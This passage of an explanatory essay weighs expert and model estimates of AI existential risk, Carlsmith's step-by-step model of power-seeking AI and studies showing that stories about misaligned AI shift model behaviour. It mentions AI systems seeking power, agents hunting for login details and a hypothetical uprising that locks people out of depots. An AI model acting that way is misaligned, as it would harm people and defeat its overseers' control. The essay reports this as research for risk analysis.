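Other estimates vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about 10%. The estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) range from effectively zero, given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its survey of AI experts found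 that many had little familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety, which may explain part of the disagreement but not all of it, since LeCun and Yampolskiy both know the arguments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, treats loss of control as a serious possibility but doesn't give it a probability. Leaving out a probability seems sensible, given how much the figures above vary.

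### What the experts worry about

No question in these surveys mentions capitalism, private ownership or a revolt, so the answers don't measure the probability of an AI revolt against capitalism. A researcher who feared an engineered virus and one who feared a robot revolt could both answer 10%. An uprising that failed wouldn't count, and neither would one that seized the depots but left people otherwise in charge of their lives. No prominent survey appears to have asked about an AI revolt against capitalism.

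Surveys about particular dangers are more relevant, and most of the dangers they cover involve people. Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven possible developments deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The most common choice was false information, at 86%, followed by authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, at 73%, and worsening economic inequality, at 71%.

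A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, with three rounds of ratings so that experts could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. The experts expected the most severe harms over the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. They thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was lower than the word suggests, because losses of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, would qualify.

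Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. The survey took place almost three years before hundreds of agents looked for login details at Hugging Face, and some of the researchers might answer differently now.

### Why a detailed story gets a small number

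Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher, made the best-known attempt to break the risk into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
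| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No step seems far-fetched, and Carlsmith gives most of them better than even odds, but multiplying the probabilities together gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

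An anti-capitalist uprising would need further steps. Suppose there is a one in two chance that many systems act together rather than one acting alone, and a one in 50 chance that they aim to replace private ownership. The probability then falls to about one in 2,000. These two figures are illustrative, and the result excludes uprisings that fail or stop short of disempowering everyone. But any reasonable figures would make the uprising less likely than the broader catastrophe.

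People find it hard to accept that adding details makes a scenario less likely, because the details also make it easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion of Poland was only one way the break could happen. A film about robots rising against their owners may likewise make an uprising seem more likely, because it shows the reasons and the battle that a survey question leaves out.

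Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a risk look too low. If someone gives each of six steps an 80% chance, the combined chance is 26%, but if the right figure for each was 95%, it should have been 74%. People tend to give later steps too low a chance because they forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. For example, a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while seeking power would be much more dangerous than today's. The result also covers only one route, and several unlikely routes can add up to a serious risk.

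### Do the films count for or against it?

Some people dismiss the danger because it sounds like *The Terminator*. Others find it more believable for having seen so many versions of it. Both are treating films as evidence, and evidence should change a person's estimate only if it would be more likely in a world where the claim was true than in one where it was false. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

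Film studios like robot revolts because they make exciting plots with clear villains. They would make such films whether or not a revolt was likely, so the films are almost no evidence either way. H. G. Wells wrote fiction about a Martian invasion in 1898 and atomic bombs in 1914, and neither became more or less likely because he had thought of it.

### When the stories are in the training text

Unlike atomic bombs, language models can be influenced by fiction, because they are trained on a great many novels. A model that has learned how fictional robots behave may behave the same way when it plays a robot, as with the Claude model that named paperclips as its secret goal. The worry is that repeated predictions of an AI uprising could help cause one that would not otherwise have happened.

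Experiments show that a model can turn a description of an AI system into behaviour without being shown examples of that behaviour. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including a statement that one called Pangolin answers in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers, but when the researchers later prompted a model to answer as Pangolin, it could reply in German.

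In a 2026 study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the worry more directly by training small language models from scratch and varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training in good conduct weakened these differences but didn't remove them. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and choosing an action in a written scenario is much easier than carrying it out, but this is fairly good evidence that stories about AI can affect what AI systems do.

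Models are trained on forecasts as well as fiction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers Grace and colleagues' first question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. These answers shouldn't count as 241 separate opinions, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including surveys and articles about those surveys.

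Removing every mention of robot revolts from the training text would be a clumsy solution, because the model would be worse at discussing the idea and perhaps worse at noticing when another agent was attempting something similar. Adding stories in which AI systems behave well looks more promising, since it produced the larger improvement in Tice's experiments.

It is also unclear how much anti-capitalism a model would pick up from these stories. Fictional machines usually want to rule people or kill them, and rarely say who should own the factories. Even in *R.U.R.*, the robots are instructed to protect the machinery and get back to work. If dispatch agents ever copied the plots in their training text, they would be more likely to lock people out of the depot than to hand it to the drivers.
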